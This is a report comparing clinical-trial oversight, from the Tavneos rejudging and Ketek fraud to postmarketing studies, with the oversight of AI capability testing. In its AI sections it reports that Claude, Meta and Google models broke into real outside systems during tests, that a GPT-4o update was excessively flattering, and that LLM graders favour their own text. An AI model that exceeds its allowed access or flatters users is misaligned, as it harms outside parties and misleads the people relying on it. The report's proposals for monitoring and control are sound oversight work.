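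| Analysis | Prednisone (164 patients) | Avacopan (166 patients) | Difference in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lock, 2019 | 90 (54.9%) | 104 (62.7%) | 8.4 (−1.7 to 18.5) | 0.1025 |
| After the nine were judged again | 90 (54.9%) | 109 (65.7%) | 12.5 (2.6 to 22.3) | 0.0132 |
| Duke, all patients, 2026 | 86 (52.4%) | 102 (61.4%) | 9.8 (−0.3 to 19.9) | 0.0564 |

The committee's charter prohibited changing the trial's electronic records after the database lock and sending the committee blinded lists of disease scores after unblinding. The FDA concluded that none of the nine rejudgings was allowed.

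### Amgen's defence and the Duke result

Amgen denies that anyone manipulated the data. It says a plan signed before the lock allowed named staff to see unblinded results and check them for "completeness and internal consistency". The charter let the sponsor comment on adjudication data and provided for second judgements. Amgen also says that nobody altered a disease score or a record of steroid use, and that the chair did not know who had received which treatment. In Amgen's view, the chair correctly applied the trial's existing rules to nine patients.

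Its best argument is that Medpace had flagged four of the nine patients in October 2019, before unblinding. The chief medical officer agreed at the time that the four could count as being in remission, but Medpace never sent their cases back to the committee. However, only two of the four were among the five patients who changed the result. The FDA accepts that there was a data entry error for a third patient among the five. It points out that the chief medical officer had classed a fourth as a non-responder at a blinded meeting in October, and changed his view only after seeing the results.

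Amgen also reports that avacopan still does better if the analysis leaves out the five patients. This is weak support, because all five were on avacopan and the committee had originally counted them as failures, so leaving them out raises the drug's success rate.

A better test came in 2026, when Amgen hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge every patient's outcome again, without knowing the treatments or the earlier decisions. Avacopan was again non-inferior at both time points, but it was no longer superior at 52 weeks. Amgen says it missed superiority by one patient.

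Duke agreed with four of the five decisive changes, so most of them were probably reasonable. Those four changes alone would have raised the number of avacopan patients in sustained remission from 104 to 108. Duke counted 102, so it must have moved at least six other avacopan patients out of sustained remission, as well as at least four patients on prednisone. ChemoCentryx could not have found these patients, because it looked only for people whom the committee might have wrongly counted as failures. Even if every correction is right, the total can be misleading when someone who knows the result decides which errors to look for.

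The FDA rejects the Duke analysis as a way to rescue the trial. It argues that every unplanned reanalysis raises the risk of a false positive, much as repeated looks during a trial do, and that a company could keep commissioning new judges until it got the answer it wanted. Amgen's statistical expert replies that Duke measured the same outcomes more carefully and did not test a new hypothesis. That is a fair defence of Duke's work, which covered every patient and followed a plan that Amgen had sent to the FDA, but it doesn't apply to the 2019 analysis, which covered nine chosen patients. In any case, Duke's result does not establish superiority.

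Amgen now relies more on non-inferiority and on reduced steroid use. MedPage Today's *New Avacopan Analysis Sent to FDA* (2026) reports that average steroid exposure was 56% lower with avacopan in the Duke analysis. This reduction could matter a lot to patients, although the trial was designed to give the other group more steroids. The FDA says it told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that it would not consider approval without superiority at 52 weeks. Amgen reads the minutes more narrowly, to mean that non-inferiority could not show that avacopan replaces steroids, a claim the drug's label does not make.

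### How the regulators found out

FDA reviewers nearly discovered the first analysis in December 2020, when they asked ChemoCentryx for its unblinding dates. The company mentioned only the database lock of 20 November 2019. The clinical study report gave the same date and stated that the study team had remained blinded until after the lock. The reviewers already had doubts about the trial and recommended against approval, but a more senior official overruled them, partly because of the superiority result.

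The FDA learned about the first analysis from a lawsuit by ChemoCentryx's shareholders. On 29 May 2025 their lawyers filed an expert's report that described the rejudging. The court dismissed the case that August without addressing the allegation. By then the FDA had questioned Amgen, which confirmed the main facts. Amgen maintains that the application contained no untrue statement and that the rules did not require a fuller account. It also says the trial's master file, which regulators could inspect, documented the changes. But it calls the omission unfortunate and concedes that it would have handled the rejudging differently.

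MedPage Today reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has retracted the trial's main article. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) learned of the problem in January 2026, and EU regulators called the data "incorrect and misleading" (American Pharmaceutical Review, *EU Finalizes Tavneos Withdrawal as European Commission Confirms Data Integrity Findings*, 2026). In June, EMA recommended revoking the drug's authorisation because its benefits were no longer proven to outweigh its risks (EMA, 2026). The European Commission revoked it on 4 August (EMA, *Tavneos*).

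In the United States, the FDA asked Amgen in January 2026 to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily. Amgen refused, and the agency formally proposed withdrawal in April. The FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* says the drug stays on sale until the company removes it or the FDA commissioner orders its removal. Amgen filed its evidence on 23 July and asked for a hearing before an advisory committee, which the commissioner can grant or refuse. About 3,500 Americans were taking the drug in February. The FDA has linked it to 76 cases of liver injury, eight of them fatal, and a safety study that the agency required at approval had enrolled only 21 of its planned 300 patients.

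ADVOCATE had a monitoring committee, blinded judges, a database lock and a written rule against late changes. But everyone who could have noticed the breach worked for ChemoCentryx or under contract to it. Medpace's staff signed the form approving the changes. The chair could not see how the company had selected the nine files. He was also the first author of the trial's main article, and ChemoCentryx's chief executive was a co-author. Someone outside the company needed to be able to check whether staff had followed the rule. If Medpace had been required to send the FDA a copy of the database at the first lock, the reviewers could have compared the two versions before approving the drug.

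### Who marks an AI test, and who can stop one

Developers and their contractors score most tests of dangerous capabilities. A computer can check some results without judgement, such as whether an attack on a test network worked. Written plans are harder to score, and the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed widely. With that much room for interpretation, it matters whether scorers know which model they are marking and what result the developer hopes for.

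Developers have no standard practice of blinding scorers, although blinding them is much easier than stopping a model from recognising a test. They could send outside experts unlabelled answers from the new model, an older model and people working without AI, in random order. The experts might still recognise a model by its style, and red teamers who talk to a model directly will usually know which one it is.

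Developers also use AI models as graders, and these can be biased too. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often recognise their own text and tended to rate it more highly than human judges did. The models tested are now old, but a developer that uses one of its models to grade another should check for the same problem.

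The one-sided search in ADVOCATE has a close parallel in AI testing. If a model unexpectedly passes a test of a dangerous capability, staff may examine the transcripts and find that it guessed, or that the answer had leaked into its training data. Some of those objections will be right, but if staff don't examine the failures as closely, they will miss attempts in which a tool broke or the grader overlooked a correct answer, and the model will look safer than it is. Rechecking every attempt, or a random sample of both passes and failures, would avoid this.

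Independent safety boards are not standard in AI, so normally nobody outside the developer has the authority to halt its internal tests. Outside evaluators can stop the tests they run themselves, but they may not know about the developer's internal ones. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models.

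A committee that meets every few months would be too slow for such cases, because a model can do damage within minutes. An automatic cut-off could serve as a stopping boundary, ending the test as soon as the model contacts a system not on an approved list. An outside monitor with live access to the logs could check that the cut-off worked and that staff did not simply restart the test.

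## Inspections and penalties for unreliable trial data

Adjudication committees, statisticians and regulators work from records that other people made. If a doctor invents a patient, the invented symptoms and blood tests will be in the locked database along with the real ones. An inspector can go to the clinic and ask to see the patient's chart.

### What an inspector does

The FDA can inspect the doctors who run a trial, the sponsor, its contractors and the ethics committee. Some inspections are periodic and some follow a complaint, but many support the review of a new drug. For these reviews, the agency picks a few sites from the trials that matter most to the application. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Refines Inspection Process Clinical Sites* reports that tight budgets make it critical to find the riskiest sites. A site is more likely to attract attention if it enrolled many patients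 or its results look odd.

The FDA usually announces an inspection in advance so that the right staff and records will be there, according to its *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025). Inspectors can arrive unannounced if advance notice might affect what they find. The site must give them access to its paper and electronic records, including audit trails, which log who changed an entry and when.

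At a hospital in the imaginary tablet trial, inspectors would compare the data the sponsor submitted with the source records: charts, laboratory reports, signed consent forms and the count of tablets handed out. They would check that each patient existed, qualified for the trial and agreed to join before treatment began. They would also look for heart attacks that appear in the charts but not in the submitted data.

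Inspectors list any objectionable findings on Form 483. The site need not reply, but if it does so in writing within 15 business days, the FDA generally considers the reply before deciding what to do. The FDA then classes the inspection as needing no action, voluntary action (the site should fix the problems itself) or official action (the problems were serious enough for staff to recommend a penalty).

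The mildest penalty is usually a public warning letter. The FDA can also exclude a site's data, reject a whole trial or disqualify a doctor from receiving experimental drugs. After some convictions, it can debar a person from working for companies that apply for drug approval. Prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges.

ICH revised its good clinical practice guideline, the standard behind these inspections, in January 2025. The new version, E6(R3), has applied in the EU since July 2025, and the FDA adopted it as guidance that September. Under E6(R3), sponsors should identify in advance which data and procedures matter most to patients' safety and the trial's result, and concentrate their checks on those. The new version also has more detail on the sponsor's duty to oversee its contractors and on computer records. For example, nobody should switch off the audit trail.

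### How many sites inspectors visit

*OIG Releases Report of FDA's Oversight of Clinical Trials*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), estimated that the FDA inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The figure is approximate because the FDA had no complete list of trials or of its own inspections. The FDA can inspect a larger share of sites for an important product. SciTechDaily (2023), reprinting a *BMJ* press release, reports that the FDA visited nine of the 153 sites (about 6%) in Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine trial before licensing the vaccine.

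Inspections related to drug research peaked at 976 in 2017 and fell to 477 in 2021, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of investigators. Numbers have since recovered. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* counts 1,076 inspections across all products and types of research, including these:

| Inspected, fiscal 2024 | No action | Voluntary action | Official action | Total |
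|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors running trials | 484 | 110 | 15 | 609 |
| Sponsors and contract research organisations | 83 | 15 | 1 | 99 |

Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, a law firm's summary, reports over 1,000 bioresearch monitoring (BIMO) inspections in fiscal year 2025, before the year had ended. The FDA sent all ten of that year's warning letters to doctors running trials and none to a sponsor.

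In 2024, 2.5% of inspections of doctors led to official action. The FDA chooses many sites because it already has doubts about them, so this figure doesn't show how many of all sites have serious problems. RAPS's *7-year FDA review finds improved GCP compliance* reports that, in one large group of inspections, the share leading to a Form 483 (a list of the inspector's findings) fell from 23.5% in 2017 to 10.4% in 2023. The FDA officials who did the study suggest that electronic systems and remote monitoring have helped sites comply better. But they were assessing their own agency's programme, and the same figures could mean that inspectors were missing more.

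The heavier penalties have been rare. Between 2000 and 2005 the FDA found serious problems 348 times, disqualified investigators 26 times and disqualified their data twice, according to CenterWatch, a trade publication.

### Ketek and the doctor with 407 patients

Telithromycin, sold as Ketek, is an antibiotic for respiratory infections. Its maker, Aventis, ran a safety trial called study 3014 because earlier trials had raised questions about side effects. The trial compared Ketek with an existing antibiotic in about 24,000 patients at some 1,800 doctors' offices. Aventis paid the doctors $400 for each patient they enrolled, according to testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008).

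Anne Kirkman Campbell practised alone in Alabama and had never run a study under FDA rules. She enrolled 407 patients in three months, more than any other doctor, while another site in the same town enrolled 12. Criminal investigators found evidence that over 200 of her patients had never taken part and that one did not exist, according to an FDA notice (2007). The indictment also accused her of inventing diagnoses and follow-up visits, and of submitting one person's blood under another's name. She pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud. A judge sentenced her to 57 months in prison and ordered her to repay about $926,000 to Aventis, treating the company as her victim.

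PPD, the contract research organisation that monitored the sites, warned Aventis in February and March 2002 that Campbell had often enrolled ten or more patients within seconds or a minute of each other. The first 360 patients had reported no side effects, and the blood results were so alike that they might have come from the same sample.

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007) to Sanofi-Aventis, the merged company, describes how Aventis investigated. A company statistician was to calculate how likely it was that so many results would match by chance, but he could not settle what counted as a match. Instead, he compared the variation in results at Campbell's site with that at two other busy sites. Because one of them showed a similar pattern, he concluded that a systematic problem at Campbell's site was unlikely. But that site might have had the same problem, as PPD had noticed, and the FDA found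 no sign that Aventis looked into it. He also checked the dates of birth for the digits that forgers tend to favour, but that test can't detect a doctor who uses real people's details.

Aventis and PPD dealt with the violations mainly by writing more than 125 memos for the file, most of them after the patients had finished the study. In July 2002 Aventis submitted the results, including Campbell's data, to the FDA.

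Paul Chew, a Sanofi-Aventis executive, told Congress that Aventis had acted in good faith but could not confirm fraud because it lacked a criminal investigator's powers. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had monitored the site for PPD, testified that Aventis knew about the fraud. Douglas Loveland, an FDA agent who investigated the company, had called its conduct "willful blindness" on steroids. Chew's defence does not address the FDA's main charge, because US rules require a sponsor to act even without proof of fraud. A sponsor that finds a doctor breaking the protocol must promptly either correct the problem or end the doctor's part in the trial and tell the FDA.

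### How the FDA handled the Ketek data

A routine FDA inspection exposed Campbell in October 2002. Inspectors eventually checked eight of the trial's sites and judged the data from four unreliable. If 1% of all the sites had been fabricating data, a random sample of eight would have had only about an 8% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁸).

In January 2003 the FDA presented study 3014 to a panel of outside experts it was consulting about Ketek, without mentioning the study's problems, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley: Drug-Safety Agency Withheld Key Information From Expert Panel*. Some members later said that the agency could have told them in confidence, and that the information might have changed their advice. In March 2004 an internal FDA memo reported "multiple instances of fraud" and concluded that nobody could vouch for the data from any site. *Grassley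 slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, quotes the memo and criticizes the agency for still naming the study as one of three principal sources on the drug's safety.

The FDA approved Ketek in 2004. Federal prosecutors later accepted that the agency had done so without relying on study 3014, and they declined to charge Aventis because this made a conviction for submitting faulty data unlikely. Robert West, the agent who investigated Campbell, testified that he had asked the FDA's drug centre in 2003 to inspect more sites. He never received an answer, but heard that the centre had refused for lack of staff and money.

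By 2006 a medical journal had reported three cases of sudden liver failure in patients taking Ketek, one of them fatal, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006). In 2007 the company removed two of the drug's uses from the label and told doctors in its *Ketek (telithromycin) Dear Healthcare Professional Letter* (2007) that the benefits no longer justified the risks for those uses. Study 3014 might not have prevented this even if it had been conducted honestly. By the rule of three, a study would need about 12,000 patients on Ketek to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 4,000, and liver failure may have been rarer.

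The FDA was slow to impose penalties. It began disqualifying Campbell in May 2006, more than two and a half years after her guilty plea. It still had not debarred her by the House hearing in February 2008, so she was legally eligible to work on trials while in prison. Congressional staff found that the agency took an average of 38 months after a conviction to start debarment.

### Synapse Labs and some 400 generic medicines

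One unreliable contractor can affect hundreds of products. To sell a generic drug, a company normally has to show that it is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the blood at about the same speed. Volunteers take both versions at different times, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood. Regulators usually require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two versions' measurements to fall between 80% and 125%. Many manufacturers hire contract firms to run these studies, and one was Synapse Labs in Pune, India.

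Spanish inspectors found irregularities in Synapse's data and faults in its documents and computer systems. The European Medicines Agency then reviewed about 400 medicines that Synapse had tested for European companies. Only a small minority had adequate evidence from elsewhere. In March 2024 the agency confirmed its advice to suspend the rest until their makers supplied new data, and the European Commission made that advice binding in May. National regulators could delay a suspension for up to two years if patients had no good alternative.

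In June 2024 the FDA also rejected Synapse's studies and told companies to repeat them elsewhere. It left the approved products on sale but stopped rating them as products that pharmacists could substitute for the original drug. Neither regulator had evidence that the medicines were harmful or ineffective, and many were probably fine, but no one could tell which. A suspension stops sales until the company proves its case, so patients don't take an unproven copy in the meantime, as they can when only the rating changes.

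### What journals tell their readers

Regulators can exclude bad data from their own decisions and still leave doctors unaware of the problem. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, examined this in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015). He and his students collected documents from FDA inspections between 1998 and 2013 that had received the agency's most serious classification, and tried to match them to published trials.

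Seife's study covered 57 trials. Inspectors had found false information in 22 of them (39%), poor records in 35 (61%) and protocol violations in 42 (74%). Only three (4%) of the 78 articles from these trials mentioned the problems, and Seife found no later correction, retraction or expression of concern that mentioned them. In one case, the FDA had judged an entire trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban unreliable, yet *The Lancet*'s article on it carried no warning.

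The FDA had blacked out so much that Seife could not identify most of the trials involved, so his 57 trials are not a representative sample. Some of the articles may have reached the right conclusion, because one bad site among hundreds may barely change a result, but readers needed to know about the bad site to judge that. Study 3014 never appeared in a journal, but *That Just Doesn't Happen* (2007), a blog post on the case, reports that a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* cited it.

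The FDA now posts its classification of each inspection. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) notes that few other details are public unless the inspection led to a warning letter or appears in a drug's review file. In September 2026 the agency's leaders promised to inspect more foreign sites and publish more of the findings. They also warned sponsors not to base an application on sites that inspectors could not enter, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. Publishing more findings should help, but a doctor reading an old article would still have to know to look for them. A 2022 *BMJ* investigation criticised the FDA for not notifying journals, much as Seife had in 2015.

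### Who can demand an AI developer's test records

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the broadest powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. The act's rules on these models, as adopted in 2024, do not give the Commission the FDA's power to enter a building and search the systems there.

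Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Other state laws rely mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

An audit's effectiveness depends partly on whom the auditor can tell about problems. PPD's monitors spotted most of the warning signs in the Ketek trial, but the firm's chief executive testified that its contract gave it no authority to report Campbell to the FDA. An AI auditor who found missing test runs but could report them only to the developer would have the same problem.

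An inspector would also need the equivalent of hospital charts:

- a complete list of test runs, including abandoned ones
- the transcript of every attempt, with the prompts, tools and computing time allowed
- each score, who or what gave it, and any later change
- a saved copy of the exact model tested

Computers can log nearly all of this automatically, which makes it cheaper to keep than medical records. But the developer controls the logs. An inspector of a drug trial can compare the sponsor's data with charts in a hospital that the sponsor doesn't own, whereas an inspector of an AI evaluation may have no records from outside the company to check against. Developers could reduce this problem by sending a copy of the logs, or a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes, to an outside body as each test runs.

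The law only partly requires developers to keep such records. The AI Act requires them to keep technical documentation of their testing and its results, which is closer to a clinical study report than to patient-level data because the developer writes it. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further and calls for developers of the most capable models to give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five samples could easily miss grading errors. If a grader had wrongly marked 5% of attempts as failures, five random transcripts would include at least one of those errors only about 23% of the time.

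The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor had it amended, contained a stricter rule. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. An inspector still could not have repeated a test on the original model unless the developer had also kept the model.

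## Safety studies promised for after approval

Regulators usually let a company collect some of the evidence about a drug after it goes on sale, in a postmarketing study. Inspectors can't check such a study until the company has run it.

Regulators have good reason to leave some safety studies until after approval. Trials before approval are usually small and short, so some side effects emerge only once a drug is in wide use, as the researcher Steven Woloshin explained in The Rheumatologist. The imaginary tablet trial, which followed patients for two years, could not have revealed a side effect that takes five years to develop. If the regulator waited for that evidence, patients would go without a drug that probably prevents heart attacks.

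The FDA has also come to accept less evidence before approval. RAPS reports that 81% of new drugs approved in 1995–1997 were supported by at least two pivotal trials (the main trials behind an application), compared with 53% in 2015–2017. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of studies per approval had continued to fall since 2016. More than two-thirds of the drugs approved in 2024 relied on a single study, according to KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026). In Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later*, Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that required post-approval studies had partly replaced pre-approval ones.

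### Required studies and promised ones

US law obliges companies to do some postmarketing studies, which the FDA calls requirements. Others are commitments, which a company and the FDA agree on when the drug is approved (*New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US*, 2022).

Most post-approval studies used to be commitments that the FDA could not force companies to finish. Pharmacy Times (2006) reported that 65% of 1,231 open studies of chemical drugs had not begun. Only 2% counted as delayed, partly because companies had agreed to many of the others before the FDA began setting timetables, so those studies had no start date to miss.

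The 2007 act that extended trial registration also let the FDA require studies of possible serious risks and fine companies that neglected those studies. By 2011, the share of studies that had not started had fallen from more than half to about 44%, or 775 studies, according to NPR (2013). But a growing proportion of the newly required studies were starting late.

### Accelerated approval and Makena

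Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve drugs for serious diseases that lack good treatments, based on an indirect measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, according to HCPLive. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug benefits patients.

Makena, a weekly hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long it can take to get results from a study promised for after approval. The FDA approved the drug in February 2011, based mainly on one trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early. About 37% of those on the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA was using later delivery as an indirect measure of the benefit that mattered, which was healthier babies.

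The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women and reported in 2019. Among women given Makena, 11.0% delivered before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given placebo. In the Makena group, 5.6% of babies died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group. Neither difference was significant. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020, but its owner contested the proposal, and the agency did not end the approval until April 2023. By then, companies had sold Makena for about twelve years, including about four after the trial failed.

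Approval had also made the trial harder to run. American women who could get the drug from a doctor had little reason to risk being given a placebo, and fewer than a quarter of PROLONG's participants were in the United States. The drug's owner then argued that the trial had failed because the women in it were at lower risk than the drug's American patients. That was possible, but the company was citing doubts about its own trial as grounds to keep selling the drug.

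A company can't sell a drug until it produces the evidence needed for approval, so delay costs it money. After approval, it earns money while the promised study runs, and a bad result could end the sales. Price increases add to the incentive to delay. An analysis by the discount website GoodRx, described in NPR's *5 things to know about the FDA's flawed approach* (2022), found that drugs with accelerated approval had 26% more price increases over ten years than other medicines. It is also harder for the regulator to act after approval, because withdrawing a drug means taking it from patients who believe it helps them.

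Deshmukh and colleagues examined 177 confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021. The median time from approval to completion was 3.5 years, ConsultantLive reports, and 54% of the trials missed their due date, according to RAPS. Companies had reported only 8% of the late trials as delayed before the due date. Some delays have innocent causes. The US health department's inspector general found that trials often fall behind when standard treatment changes or a drug gets a new owner, Medical Economics reports. But four companies had trials that were more than five years past their original completion dates.

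### Two verdicts in 2026

Two assessments in 2026 seem to disagree about how often companies finish these studies. A July article in *JAMA Network Open*, described in RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials*, found that companies had met their obligations for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them. In September, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026), in KFF Health News, reported that hundreds of studies were behind schedule or overdue.

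According to the FDA's own report on fiscal 2024, 1,147 of 1,636 open postmarketing requirements and 307 of 386 open commitments were on schedule, leaving 568 studies that were not (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*).

| | July article | KFF Health News | FDA report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covered | 88 trials of 59 drugs | Studies of drugs and devices | 2,022 open studies of drugs |
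| Test applied | Complete by the end of 2023 | Delayed or overdue | On the original schedule |
| Result | 76 complete (86%) | Hundreds behind | 1,454 on schedule (72%) |

Only 59 of the 370 drugs that the July article started with had obligations that it counted. Most new drugs come with at least one postmarketing study, so the researchers probably used a narrow definition that left out many registries and other studies. The "nearly nine in ten" is a share of trials, and the share of drugs could be lower. If each of the 12 unfinished trials was for a different drug, companies had completed all the counted trials for 47 of the 59 drugs (80%). A trial counted as complete if it finished by the end of 2023, even if that was well after its deadline. Among the completed trials, companies published safety results less often than efficacy results.

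A count of open studies has the opposite bias and overstates the share that run late, because slow studies stay open longer. Suppose the FDA orders 100 studies a year, each due in three years. Ninety finish on time and ten take twelve years. After twelve years, 390 studies will be open: 300 ordered in the last three years and 90 older ones, all overdue. So 23% of open studies are overdue, although only 10% of studies finish late. The FDA's public database has this bias because the agency removes finished studies within a year, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*.

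Much also depends on what the agency's labels mean:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Not started, but the planned start date has not passed |
| Ongoing | Under way and on or ahead of the original schedule |
| Delayed | Behind the original schedule |
| Terminated | The company stopped early and has not filed a final report |
| Submitted | The company has filed a final report and the FDA has not yet ruled on it |
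| Fulfilled | The FDA accepts that the company did what it had to |
| Released | The FDA has dropped the obligation because the study is no longer feasible or useful |

Companies generally can't remove the "delayed" label by agreeing to a later deadline, because the FDA normally measures progress against the original schedule. But the FDA judges each phase separately and removes the label if the next phase is on time. A company that finished enrolling patients a year late could lose the label by filing its final report on the planned date. That seems fair, though anyone who checks only the latest status won't learn of the earlier delay.

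Generous original deadlines are a bigger problem. For one group of accelerated approvals, the FDA set deadlines for reporting results a median of 50 months after approval, 30 months longer than the trials themselves lasted, RAPS reports. Companies need some of that time to set up a trial and recruit patients. The FDA also ordered the maker of the diabetes drug Victoza to run a 15-year registry of thyroid cancer cases, according to The Rheumatologist. Such a study could be on schedule for more than a decade without settling whether the drug causes cancer.

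In 2017, researchers and the FDA disagreed about the progress of studies the agency had required after approval. Woloshin's team followed 614 studies required in 2009 and 2010 and found that after five to six years, 54% were complete and 20% had never started. *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) reports the agency's reply that 88% of all requirements were on schedule. The figures could both be right, since a study can be on schedule and still be years from completion.

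The FDA's preferred measure, the share of requirements on schedule, has fallen since then. It was 88% in fiscal 2015 and about 74% in 2020 (based on figures in CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*), and 70% in 2024. The pandemic probably explains part of the fall.

### The Tavneos safety study

Hilzenrath reports that FDA reviewers objected to the limited safety data the company supplied for Tavneos, the vasculitis drug whose maker had outcomes judged again after unblinding. When the agency approved the drug, it required a study, partly to look for liver damage.

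By autumn 2025, four years after approval, the post-approval safety study had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients. At that pace, it would need more than fifty years to finish enrolling. Even if none of the 21 had a liver injury, the 95% upper bound on the risk of liver injury would be about 13%, compared with 1% if the study enrolled all 300 patients and found no cases.

Reports of liver injuries that the FDA has linked to Tavneos revealed the danger without the promised study, but they can't show how common such injuries are. Doctors don't report every case, and the reports have no comparison group. In August 2026 the FDA's database still listed the study as delayed. By then the agency was trying to withdraw the drug, which gives patients and doctors even less reason to join the study.

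### The reform of 2022

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report their progress every six months. The law also sped up the procedure for withdrawing a drug whose trial fails. The trial requirement would have made little difference to Makena in 2011, because its confirmatory trial, PROLONG, had begun in 2009, but a faster withdrawal would have mattered more.

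The FDA has used both powers. In March 2024 it declined to approve Regeneron's odronextamab for two types of lymphoma, and the company said the only obstacle was that enrolment in the confirming trials had not progressed far enough. In February 2024 the agency withdrew its approval of the myeloma drug Pepaxto, about seven months after formally proposing to. The same process had taken two and a half years for Makena. Pepaxto was an easier test, however, because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

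It is too early to say whether confirming trials now finish sooner. If they took the earlier median of 3.5 years, trials for drugs approved in 2023 would only now be ending. The reform covers only accelerated approvals. Tavneos had an ordinary approval, so the FDA could not have used the new power to make the company start its safety study before approval.

### AI models released before their safety reports

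AI developers have also released products with the evidence to follow. The clearest cases are from 2024 and 2025, when they were mostly bound only by their own promises:

| Model or product | First release | What the developer had promised | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | A "forthcoming" system card | System card on 8 August 2024 |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | A system card when it widened access | System card on 25 February 2025, with wider access |
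| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experiment | A model card at general release | Short card on 16 April, fuller report in June 2025 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | A final safety framework by May 2025 | Framework and model card on 20 August 2025 |

OpenAI and Google kept the promises in the table only because they had promised so little. Each company decided when its own duty began. Google could call Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental while members of the public were using it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

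A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, and OpenAI and Google said they had tested these models before release. But outsiders can't tell whether the tests were finished until they see the report. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main tests of GPT-4o into about a week, though the company denied cutting corners.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that it had not determined whether the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway and said that it needed to study the matter further. This approach was more cautious than accelerated approval because Anthropic acted as if the model had crossed the threshold, but it still depended on the company to finish the study.

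A dated, enforceable obligation would remove some of that discretion. It would specify the test, the exact version of the model, the minimum elicitation and the day the results were due. An outside body would keep the original due date on record, publish the study's status and impose a penalty fixed in advance. Rules now in force in California and the EU set dates but leave developers much of the choice of tests. California requires large developers to publish a report, including a summary of their risk assessments, by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The EU's code of practice lets a developer in some circumstances deliver its full report to the AI Office up to 15 business days after release, if it supplies an interim report.

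The deadlines would have to be far shorter than the FDA's. Anthropic announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 69 days after the date on their system card. A report as late as the one on GPT-4o, which took 87 days, would have described a model its developer had already replaced. A fine a year later may also be too slow, so the penalty could be an automatic limit on access once the deadline passes.

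### Withdrawing a model

Developers can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers much faster than a company can recall a drug, because they do not have to retrieve stock from pharmacies or notify doctors. In April 2025, three days after releasing an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI began to reverse it. But developers still face commercial pressure to keep models available. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, user complaints led it to restore the model for paying customers within days. A regulator that ordered a popular model offline would face the same complaints, and probably some from businesses that had built products on it.

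A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. It can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it can't delete the copies that people have downloaded. Users can also retrain those copies to remove the model's refusals. Leftover pills are eventually used up or expire, but people can keep copying the weights as long as one copy survives.

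A safety study done after a model's weights are published could still give governments warning and help defenders prepare, but no one could take the model out of use if the results were bad. A developer that wants to publish weights could first offer the model through its own servers, finish the outstanding tests while it can still switch the model off, and release the weights only if the results are acceptable.

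## Proposals to preregister dangerous capability tests

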